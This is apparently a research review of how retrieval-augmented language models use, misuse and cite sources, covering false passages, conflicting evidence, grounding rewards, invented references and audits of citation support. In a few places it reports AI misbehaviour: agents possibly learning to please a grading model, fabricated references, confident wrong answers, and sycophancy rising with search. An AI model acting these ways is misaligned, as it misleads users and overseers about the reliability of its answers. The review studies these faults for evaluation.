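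Those figures need careful interpretation, because if a person writes "The director of this film is David Nutter" and then asks who directed it, a model may reasonably treat the sentence as part of an exercise. The models also could not answer many of the questions unaided, so in those cases they had no correct answer to give up. But on the best-known third of the subjects, both models followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time.

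The instructions in the prompt had the largest effect on whether a model followed the false sentence. Jeripity Venkata tested 100 of the questions with two prompts. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five models in the study followed the false sentence every time or almost every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time.

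Bal and Puhan told their model to use only the retrieved documents. Many developers of reference services would do the same, because this instruction discourages the model from making things up, but it also removes the model's resistance to incorrect documents.

### Telling a model to check

One compromise is to tell the model to check each passage before using it. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested this on 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, they had a language model write a true passage, a false one and one that lacked the answer. In a plain prompt, they told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they judged correct. In a "verify" prompt, they told the models to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or decline to answer.

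The table gives the share of false passages whose answer the model adopted. The cutoff is the date when a model's training knowledge ends.

| Model and events | Plain prompt | "Verify" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, before the cutoff | 42.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.1, after the cutoff | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini, before the cutoff | 33.9% | 87.0% |
| o4-mini, after the cutoff | 80.5% | 94.2% |

On older events, the instruction to verify made both models much more likely to repeat a falsehood from a passage, mostly on questions they had answered correctly under the plain prompt. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

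The "verify" prompt asked for a check and also made the passage the main authority. Lai and Huang separated these two instructions on 902 of the newer questions and found that the check was not the problem. Giving the passage priority without any check raised the adoption of false answers, and adding the check lowered it again in all five models they compared.

Another prompt warned the model about misleading passages and told it to prioritize its own knowledge. On older events, it recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost with the "verify" prompt, and it changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point.

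That remedy depends on the model having already learned the right answer. Without a passage, the models could answer only 1.3–10.0% of the questions about events after their cutoffs, and GPT-5.1 accepted more than nine in ten false passages about those events with either of the first two prompts. A model may have learned as little about an obscure older fact, such as a small city's population in 1963, as about last week's events. When the model has not learned the answer, a second source is probably better protection.

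### When the sources disagree with each other

A second source helps only if the model handles the disagreement well. Suppose the prompt contains a city table for 1960, with 40,000 people, and a county table for 1970, with 110,000. A model that overlooks the difference may estimate the 1963 population as

40,000 + (3 ÷ 10) × (110,000 − 40,000) = 61,000.

Both counts are in the documents and the arithmetic is correct, but the result describes neither the city nor the county.

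Yang and colleagues assembled 5,781 examples of conflicting evidence and tested seven models on them. Where one answer was right, the best model scored 68.0% on conflicts about dates, 61.5% on misinformation and 44.3% on conflicts between chains of reasoning. The reasoning conflicts included medical cases in which two written arguments reached different diagnoses and one contained a faulty step.

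The researchers measured how much each passage raised the probability of the model's answer to questions that called for a balanced summary, and found a bias towards earlier passages. For names shared by several people or things, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the influence on a small Llama model. The examples had about three passages on average, so an even share would have been roughly a third. If the county table comes first in the prompt, its position may give it more influence than its content warrants.

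The language of the question can also determine which source a model follows. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They altered a fact in the English article and asked about it in both languages. With the same two articles in the prompt, the answers matched the non-English article an average of 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English. When the English article lacked the fact, the commercial models took it from the other article almost equally well with questions in either language.

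The gap persisted when the researchers swapped the two accounts. GPT-5.5 then gave the fact from the English article for 76.5% of the English questions and 20.4% of the non-English questions. Reading ability can't explain this, because the same models could use the foreign-language article when no other article competed with it. Ki and colleagues argue that an answer should show the disagreement when the evidence doesn't settle it.

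Extra training also reduced the gap, from 63.0 points to 1.5 in one small Llama model. But the training rewarded the original fact and penalised the altered one, so someone had to know in advance which was right. Switching off the attention heads most closely linked to the preference needed no such training but reduced the gap by only 4.8 points on average.

A simpler approach is to point out the conflict and have the model answer again. *ConflictScore* (2026) tried this on multiple-choice questions where the software had found conflicting evidence. GPT-4.1-mini corrected about 16 of its 43 wrong answers and changed about 8 of its 207 right answers to wrong ones. The open model gpt-oss-20b corrected 25 of 39 wrong answers and changed 7 of 182 right answers to wrong ones. The samples are small, but the method doesn't require knowing in advance which source is right.

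### Lost qualifiers

A model may choose the right source and figure but omit the words that qualify the figure. It may shorten "about 43,000, if growth was steady" to "43,000", or describe a proposed law as a law. Suzgun and colleagues attributed only 1.5% of the chatbots' errors to a dropped or misapplied qualifier, which makes the problem look minor.

The test was poorly suited to detecting lost qualifiers, however, because the chatbots chose from five ready-made options and had few chances to drop a qualifier themselves. Some options had already lost one. For example, "more than 34%" in the article became "34%" in the correct option. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, so this is a small example of a model dropping a qualifier. Lost qualifiers may well be more common in free-form answers.

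### False premises

The error can also be in the question, as when someone asks what the 1963 census found. Suzgun and colleagues tested this with the same kind of BBC questions they used in their main study. They made a small change to each, such as naming the wrong person or organisation, and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

On ordinary questions from the same four days, the four chatbots scored between 88% and 96%. On the altered questions they scored between 19% and 70%. The researchers also counted how often each chatbot flagged or corrected the false premise in its reasoning:

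| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

A chatbot that picked options at random would have scored about 17%, so GPT-5 did hardly better than chance. Grok had the highest score although it missed about two in five false premises. Claude caught many more of them than Grok but often chose a wrong option afterwards. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that noticing an error and recovering the right answer are partly separate abilities. They suggest that Grok's search often found the correct facts even when Grok had not questioned the premise.

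The scoring complicates that explanation. One altered question asked what percentage of the Project 2025 policies the White House had begun or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The BBC had reported 53%, but the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. The test counted 53% as wrong, which left only "Insufficient information". If Claude had explained the mistaken attribution and then picked 53%, the test would still have marked it wrong, although a librarian might also reply that the number is 53% but comes from a different organisation.

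The test probably exaggerates how badly people would do with a chatbot that flags the error. Failing to flag the error is still a fault, and GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Each chatbot answered only 100 altered questions, all in English and written to mislead. The difference between Gemini and Claude could be due to chance, but the difference between Grok and GPT-5 is much too large for that.

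### Training models to reason from what they find

An agent that searches several times typically writes out its reasoning after each search, and that reasoning can depart from the sources. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and a numerical reward strengthens the behaviour that led to success. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not directly reward careful use of the retrieved passages.

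*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined agents trained in this way. A separate language model judged whether the reasoning after each search was grounded in the retrieved text, consistent with it and responsive to it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document, 56.4% of these reasoning steps passed for an agent called Search-R1 and 58.6% for one called ReSearch. On simpler questions, the pass rate was around 70% for both agents.

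Correct answers did not guarantee sound reasoning. An agent called DeSA-7B got 42.4% of the HotpotQA answers exactly right, close to Search-R1's 43.3%, but a judge passed its reasoning at only 16.0% of the steps. A low score doesn't always mean the agent made something up, since the judge also failed reasoning that ignored the passages. One version of Search-R1 often went on to its next query without discussing the results it had just retrieved.

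The remedy that Zhou, Feng and colleagues propose, called VERITAS, changes the reward. In its fullest form it is

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning grounded in the passages + 0.02 × answer supported by the reasoning

A smaller model, trained on 24,000 labelled examples, assesses the grounding. The agent first goes through the training questions once with a reward for correct answers only, and the extra reward terms are then phased in.

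The version with just the grounding term worked best. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the grounding score rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and the share of exactly correct answers from 43.1% to 44.7%. When the researchers applied the grounding reward from the start, grounding reached 0.766 but accuracy was only 43.3%. They suspect that the early reward discouraged the agent from exploring and trained it to write answers that the judge would score highly.

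That suspicion applies to the main result as well, because the same model supplied the grounding reward and graded the finished agents. Some of the improvement may come from the agents learning to satisfy that particular model. The gain in correct answers doesn't depend on the model's grades, but it is small. Grounding also improved unevenly, rising only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2Wiki, a set of multi-step questions.

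Better written reasoning still helps a person check how an agent got from a census table to an estimate. It is weaker evidence of what produced the answer because, as Lai and Huang note, a model's written explanation need not match the computation behind it. An agent could cite both census counts, show the calculation correctly and still have taken its estimate of 43,000 from memory.

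## Whether citations support the answer

A citation lets a reader check an answer without knowing how the model produced it. The check succeeds only if the cited work exists, the link opens, the page is on the right topic, and the page supports the sentence. Suppose the sentence gives a city's population. A citation to a made-up "Special City Census, 1963" fails because the work does not exist, and a citation to a census table that has moved to a new address fails because the link does not open. A page on the city's architecture is on the wrong topic. The county's population table is on the right topic but does not support a sentence about the city.

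Each step takes more work to check than the one before. Software can test a link in a second, but judging support requires reading the page. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose. For example, an old leaflet may support a sentence about a drug's dose word for word but be too out of date to guide someone taking the drug.

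### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that researchers still use. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement. Every statement about the outside world counts towards recall, however obvious, so a statement with no citation lowers the score.

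Suppose a chatbot answers the population question with five statements:

| Statement | Sources cited | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The city had 40,000 people in 1960. | 1960 census table | The count |
| 2. It gained 10,000 people by 1970. | 1960 census table; newspaper report | The 1960 count in one, the 1970 count in the other |
| 3. Steady growth gives about 43,000 for 1963. | None | |
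| 4. Most newcomers worked at the car factory. | Tourism page | A mention of the factory, but nothing about its workers |
| 5. The city limits did not change in the 1960s. | Newspaper report; tourism page | The fact in the report, nothing relevant on the tourism page |

The citations fully support three of the five statements (1, 2 and 5), so recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Four of the six citations count towards precision. The census table supports statement 1, and the newspaper report supports statement 5. The two sources for statement 2 fully support it only when taken together, but both count under the rule that Liu and colleagues use. The two citations of the tourism page don't count. Precision is therefore 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

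A system could raise precision or recall without raising the other. Citing every page on the web after each statement would give high recall but very low precision, and an answer with a single safe citation would have perfect precision. Researchers therefore often combine the two in an F₁ score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.63 here.

Liu and colleagues used human judges, but many later studies use a language model. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing illustrated reports, accepts a citation if it supports the claim alone, or if the remaining citations no longer support the claim once it is removed. Both sources for statement 2 also pass this test.

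In early 2023, Liu and colleagues tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The systems whose answers seemed most helpful had the smallest share of supporting citations, possibly because some of the others copied closely from their sources, which made their citations more accurate but their answers less useful. This pattern comes from only four systems, all long out of date.

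### Invented references

A model without search can attribute a plausible but made-up title to a real author. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and looked for each one in three scholarly databases. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined links from systems that search. They counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy.

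| Model | Search | Share invented | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 11.4% of references | Naser, March 2026 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | No | 28.9% of references | Naser, March 2026 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 45.3% of references | Naser, March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 56.8% of references | Naser, March 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 3.0% of links | Rao and colleagues, April 2026 |
| OpenAI deep research | Yes | 3.5% of links | Rao and colleagues, April 2026 |
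| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 4.8% of links | Rao and colleagues, April 2026 |
| GPT-4o search preview | Yes | 8.8% of links | Rao and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | Yes | 13.3% of links | Rao and colleagues, April 2026 |

The two halves of the table don't measure quite the same thing, since a chatbot can give a wrong link for a real article. Both methods can also count real sources as invented, because scholarly databases have gaps and a page that disappeared before the archive saved it looks as if it never existed. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but this error raises them. Even so, most of the rates with search are well below most of those without it.

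The rates also depend heavily on the test. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected 331,809 references from 13 models across 40 areas of computer science. They judged 14.2% of DeepSeek V3.1's references invalid, about half the rate that Naser measured for the same model. The rate was 50.9% for GPT-5 and 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Their prompt demanded an exact number of references and forbade an empty list, so a model that ran out of real works could comply only by inventing the rest. Digital libraries had the highest rate of any subject, at 80.2%.

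References to recent publications are particularly unreliable. Xu and colleagues found that the invalid share rose from 27.6% of references dated 2000 to 98.8% of those dated 2025, and in Naser's test every model invented more references when asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones. A model's training data will contain many citations of a famous old paper but few or none of a paper published last year.

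Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, also tested models without search, including Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o. Their software could confirm at most 47.5% of any model's references. It could not determine whether many of the others were real or fabricated.

Naser's models gave no formal references unless the prompt asked for them, but some products give them unasked. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, which tested nine chatbots on surgical questions, only four gave no references unless asked. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* reports that medical librarians testing a GPT-4 chat tool also received unrequested references. They checked 162 and could confirm that 60 existed. Newer models may do better, especially with more time to reason. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and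 Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports this improvement for one model.

One result seems to contradict the evidence that search helps. When Xu and colleagues turned on search and step-by-step reasoning, the average invalid rate rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. However, they used switches on a third-party service, which may not provide the full search system of each model's developer.

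### News excerpts and medical answers

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, tested eight AI search tools for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) that March. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link, which made 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

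The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, but only 15 of its responses indicated uncertainty. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct and more incorrect answers than the free versions because they left fewer queries unanswered. Grok 3 cited links that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 responses.

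This is a good test of whether a tool can find one exact source and report when it can't. It is a poor estimate of how often everyday answers are wrong, because few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt. Some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, and the tools should have declined to answer those queries. The researchers ran each query only once, and the companies have since replaced most of these products. Some faults also matter more to publishers than to readers. A link to a copy on Yahoo News deprives the original outlet of credit, but the reader can still check the quotation there.

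SourceCheckup, a 2025 study of medical answers, tested whether cited sources supported individual statements. Suzgun and colleagues cite it for the estimate that 30–50% of statements may lack adequate support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model used retrieval.

### Long research reports

Agents that write long reports cite far more sources than chatbots do, and in 2026 several teams audited them. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models 130 research questions. Software extracted each cited sentence from the reports and fetched the page behind the link. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are some of the results:

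| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link will nearly always reach a relevant page but often will not find the cited claim there. Newer models were not reliably better, since Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

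The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call "factual accuracy", measures citation support, so a true sentence with the wrong link fails. The test is also strict because it compares each sentence with one source at a time. Statement 2 in the population example would fail twice, although its two sources together prove it. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the writer didn't mean it to cover.

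Partial support may account for much of the shortfall. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions, counted it separately. Nearly all the citations led to real works, except those from one model, GLM-5.1, which invented identifiers for clinical trials. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it. A pass-or-fail test combines the last two groups, though a reader would treat them very differently.

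Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research the agent could do by limiting its tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. Longer research may also produce more sentences that draw on several sources, which this test penalises. Some of the percentages seem to come from small samples (78.6% is 11 out of 14, for example), so the size of the fall is uncertain.

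### Why search fixes one fault and leaves the other

A model that searches receives each page's title and address and only has to copy them. Developers can also have ordinary software reject any address that the search did not return. Rao and colleagues suggest that such a restriction may explain the low rate of invented links from OpenAI's deep research. But the archive had never saved any of the dead links from GPT-4.1 and three related OpenAI models, which suggests that some models with search still write addresses from memory.

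Ensuring that a cited page supports a sentence in the answer is harder than copying the page's address correctly. The model may combine two sources and cite only one, drop a condition, or add a detail it learned in training. Finding these errors requires comparing the meaning of the sentence with that of the page, which a simple rule can't do.

In a research agent, the text may also pass through several models before it reaches the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems in which one component searches, another writes notes and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences or extracts sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 62.0% for the component that summarised all the documents from a search and 70.8% for the one that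 wrote notes.

The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its input did not fully support. In the rest, the input contained the information, but the orchestrator left out the citation, gave only some of the citations needed, or relied on uncited notes. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it original extracts instead of notes raised citation recall by about five points.

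### Counting citations

If support is so uneven, the number of citations should be a poor guide to quality. Suzgun and colleagues compared how often six chatbots cited anything with how often they answered news questions correctly. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and got 85.0% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Across all six, the rank correlation was 0.31, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 54% of the time (p = 0.54).

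Six systems are too few to show much. The correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a rough 95% interval around the measured value runs from −0.7 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. Leaving out GPT-4o-mini, the oldest and weakest model, reduces the correlation to 0.10. The result gives no reason to trust a chatbot because it cites often, but it doesn't prove that citation rate and accuracy are unrelated. Because it compares different chatbots, it also can't show whether a given chatbot's cited answers are more reliable than its uncited ones.

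### Automatic checkers and their errors

The simplest checkers test links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which reports whether a link is live, dead but archived, or probably invented. The models could use it to correct their answers before finishing. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. Even a perfect link checker would accept a live page that contains nothing about the claim.

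Other checkers look for the cited work. Xu and colleagues built one that searches databases and then the web for a reference's title, and flags the reference if the closest match is not similar enough. People reviewed 400 references written by language models that the checker had judged invalid, and agreed with it on 392. The researchers then ran the checker on 2.2 million references in published computer science papers. It flagged 2,530, of which only 739, or 29%, proved invalid.

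The large difference comes mainly from the share of invalid references in each set. About half of the model-written references were invalid, while almost all of the published ones were real. The checker wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand published references, but these false alarms still outnumbered the invalid references it caught. A librarian who ran the same checker on a careful scholar's bibliography would spend most of the follow-up time on works that exist. Test collections can hide this problem when they contain a high share of fake references, such as the 31% in *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for such checkers.

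Naser's checker made a similar mistake. A model with web search checked a sample of 75 references that the checker had classified as invented and found that 8 were real. The instructions in some tests lead to the same mistake. *CiteCheck* (2026) told the web-searching models in its comparison to treat any citation they could not verify as fabricated. A 1963 city report that exists only in print would count as fabricated under that rule.

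Language models can do worse than guessing when asked whether a reference is valid. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with search turned on, and average accuracy was 38%. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. The task was harder than spotting entirely made-up references, because a reference to a real paper with the wrong title or year also counted as invalid.

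Errors by the checkers that judge support matter most, because the audits of research reports depend on them. The checker used by Hirsch and colleagues agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. People also disagreed with one another, so some of the mismatch reflects hard cases. In *OpenBioRQ*, one model judged that 15.9% of the real citations did not support their claims, while a second model judged that 10.6% did not.

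Errors of this kind can make good reports look worse than they are. Suppose the pages support 80% of a report's citations, and the checker is wrong about one in five of both the supported and the unsupported ones. The measured score is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The checker's errors alone lower the report's score by 12 points. If the checker makes the same errors on every model's reports, the models keep the same ranking, but the gaps between their scores shrink. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50–100 of its decisions by hand. They also warn that a judge may favour text from its own model, which could make the ranking wrong too.

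## How much search improves accuracy

A cited page can support a sentence and still be wrong, so good citations don't guarantee a true answer. To measure what search adds to factual accuracy, researchers give a model the same questions with search on and with search off. Comparing two chatbots can't isolate the effect, because the one with the better search engine may also have learned more in training.

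The measured effect of turning search on depends on whether the model or the software decides when to search. If the model decides, the test measures the value of having a search tool, and the results include questions for which the model never used it. If the software forces a search every time, the results include searches that the model might sensibly have skipped.

### Right, wrong and declined answers

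A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know". Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about the populations of small cities, with these invented results:

| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 65 |
| Wrong | 10 | 25 |
| Declined | 40 | 10 |

Search raises accuracy from 50% to 65%, but it also raises the number of wrong answers from 10 to 25 per 100 questions. The chatbot answers 30 more questions and gets only half of them right. The share of its answers that are right therefore falls from 83% (50 of 60) to 72% (65 of 90).

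Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a company that evaluates AI models, has two measures that deal with this. The net score is

100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

and comes to 40 in both columns, so on this measure the chatbot has gained nothing. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. It rises from 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, to 25 ÷ 35, or 71%. The net score lets one right answer cancel one wrong one, which may be reasonable for a pub quiz but not for drug doses.

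Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 with browsing off. The o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong. The small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half the questions. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini is higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

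### Same-day news

Suzgun and colleagues ran their main BBC news test from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, and the French service for Africa. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service, for a total of 2,100. Six chatbots answered all of them with search available.

Each question stated the date, asked for a specific detail such as a figure or a place, and offered five options. The wrong options included numbers close to the correct one and facts attributed to the wrong person. All the models' training data ended at least a year before the test.

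| Chatbot | Released | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (search version) | March 2025 | 69.0% |

At these rates, a person using Gemini 3 Flash would get a wrong answer about once in 22 questions, and a person using GPT-5 about once in 7. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Gemini 3 Flash came first on questions it had written, so its lead of 0.6 points over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

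The researchers compare these scores with those on RealTimeQA, an earlier test based on weekly news quizzes, on which the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is better evidence that systems have improved than of how much they have improved. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since February, so the table no longer describes their best products.

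### Multiple choice and free response

People rarely give a chatbot five options to choose from. To find out how much the options helped, Suzgun and colleagues asked the chatbots the questions from one day, 6 April 2026, with and without them. Three language models graded the answers given without options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on the grader, a fall of 16 to 17 points. The fall ranged from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers could compare in only four languages, to about 22 for GPT-4o mini. The chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options.

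Blind guessing explains only a small part of the fall. If a chatbot answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random from five options for the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 5. A score of 86.9% then means *k* is 83.6%, so guessing would add about 3 points.

Multiple-choice options also help a chatbot that has found roughly the right information. One question asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, according to 2023 data. GPT-5 found 357,053 licences and a 2019 population of 5,130,251, calculated a rate of about 6.05 per 100 people, and chose the nearest option, 6,240 per 100,000. That option was right, but GPT-5 had made a mistake in the division. The correct result is 6.96 per 100, which is about as close to the right option as to a wrong one that gave 7.7% of adults.

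The grading also contributed to the fall. The graders marked replies such as "I could not find this" as incorrect, so a free-response score of 70% doesn't imply that 30% of the answers were false. The multiple-choice version offered no way to decline, which rewarded guessing.

### Turning search off

Suzgun and colleagues then repeated the February questions from the US and Canada service with search disabled. The newer chatbots scored 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. GPT-5's score fell the least, by 31 points, and Grok 4's fell the most, by 46. Out of 25 questions a day, Grok got an average of 0.8 wrong with search and 12.2 wrong without it. Its high score in the main test therefore came largely from good retrieval.

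Without search, the models scored around 57% on news that none of them could have learned in training, well above the 20% expected from guessing. Models can answer many questions about a new event partly from older knowledge, and a model that knows the people and institutions involved can rule out some options. For example, the gun licence question was about statistics from 2023, although the news story that prompted it was from February 2026.

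Some of the correct answers without search were lucky, so the researchers treat 31–46 points as a lower bound on the share of these questions that needed a search. That is reasonable for same-day news, but the figure would be a poor estimate of how much search helps with reference questions in general, because the researchers deliberately chose facts too new for the models to have learned.

### Questions from real users

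*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) labelled 3,077 information-seeking queries on sensitive subjects such as health, money and law, taken from real conversations with chatbots between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 1,162 were "factoid" queries, which a single verifiable source can answer. Examples include "When was the first child labor law passed?" and whether someone allergic to azithromycin can take amoxicillin. The rest were requests for advice, comparison or judgement.

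The researchers measured factuality only for factoid queries. A program called Loki split each free-form answer into claims, picked out those worth checking, searched Google for evidence and used GPT-5.4 mini to judge the claims. Scores run from 0 to 1. All three models date from 2026.

| Model | Search off | Search on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 | +0.006 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 | +0.049 |
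| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 | −0.026 |

Only Gemini's gain was statistically significant. The researchers used a one-sided test for improvement, so they could not tell from it whether Claude's fall was more than chance. The changes they report in the text match those in the table.

Ceron and colleagues write that search generally reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy), but their table shows the average rate rising from 9.0% to 19.1% with search. The increase comes almost entirely from Claude, whose rate rose from 7.6% to 37.5% on factoid queries and from 10.3% to 48.5% on the others. Gemini's rate fell on both. The confusion probably arose because the table subtracts the rate with search from the rate without it, so a negative number means that search increased sycophancy.

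A rise in sycophancy doesn't necessarily mean more false statements, because the criterion covers empty flattery such as "Great question!" as well as accepting a doubtful premise. The factuality scores are better evidence of accuracy, but they also have limits. If Loki wrongly rejected one true claim in ten, a perfect answer would score 0.90, and models scoring close to that would have little room to improve. On the other hand, Loki checks claims against web pages, which should favour answers written from web pages, and the scores still showed little benefit from search.

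### What the model already knows

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two studies is that the models already knew most of the answers to the WildSEEK questions and few of the answers to the BBC ones. A formula shows how much this matters. Let *k* be the share of questions that the model gets right without search, *g* the share of the remaining questions that search enables it to get right, and *h* the share of right answers that search spoils. Then

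change in accuracy = (1 − *k*) × *g* − *k* × *h*

Suppose search corrects 80% of the answers a model would get wrong without it, but introduces errors into 5% of those it would get right. If the model already knows half the answers, search raises its accuracy by 37.5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.375). If it knows 95% of them, accuracy falls by 0.75 points (0.05 × 0.8 − 0.95 × 0.05 = −0.0075). The measured benefit of the same search engine can therefore vary widely between tests, depending on how many answers the model already knows.

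Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested both kinds of question on the same models. They used 200 multiple-choice questions on well-known facts and 200 on news from 17 and 18 November 2025, each with a "not enough information" option. Without search, all five models got between 98.5% and 99.5% of the well-known facts right. The news questions gave very different results, here for two models from late 2025:

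| | GPT-5 mini, search off | GPT-5 mini, search on | Grok 4 Fast, search off | Grok 4 Fast, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 36.5% | 82.5% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Declined | 49.5% | 14.0% | 70.0% | 15.5% |
| Wrong | 14.0% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |

With search, both models declined far less often and made fewer errors, unlike the chatbot in the invented example, probably because a web page with the answer existed for most of these questions. Flaws in the test caused some of the remaining failures. A few questions referred to "the article" without naming it, and one of the test's answers gave 18 November 2025 as a Sunday when it was a Tuesday.

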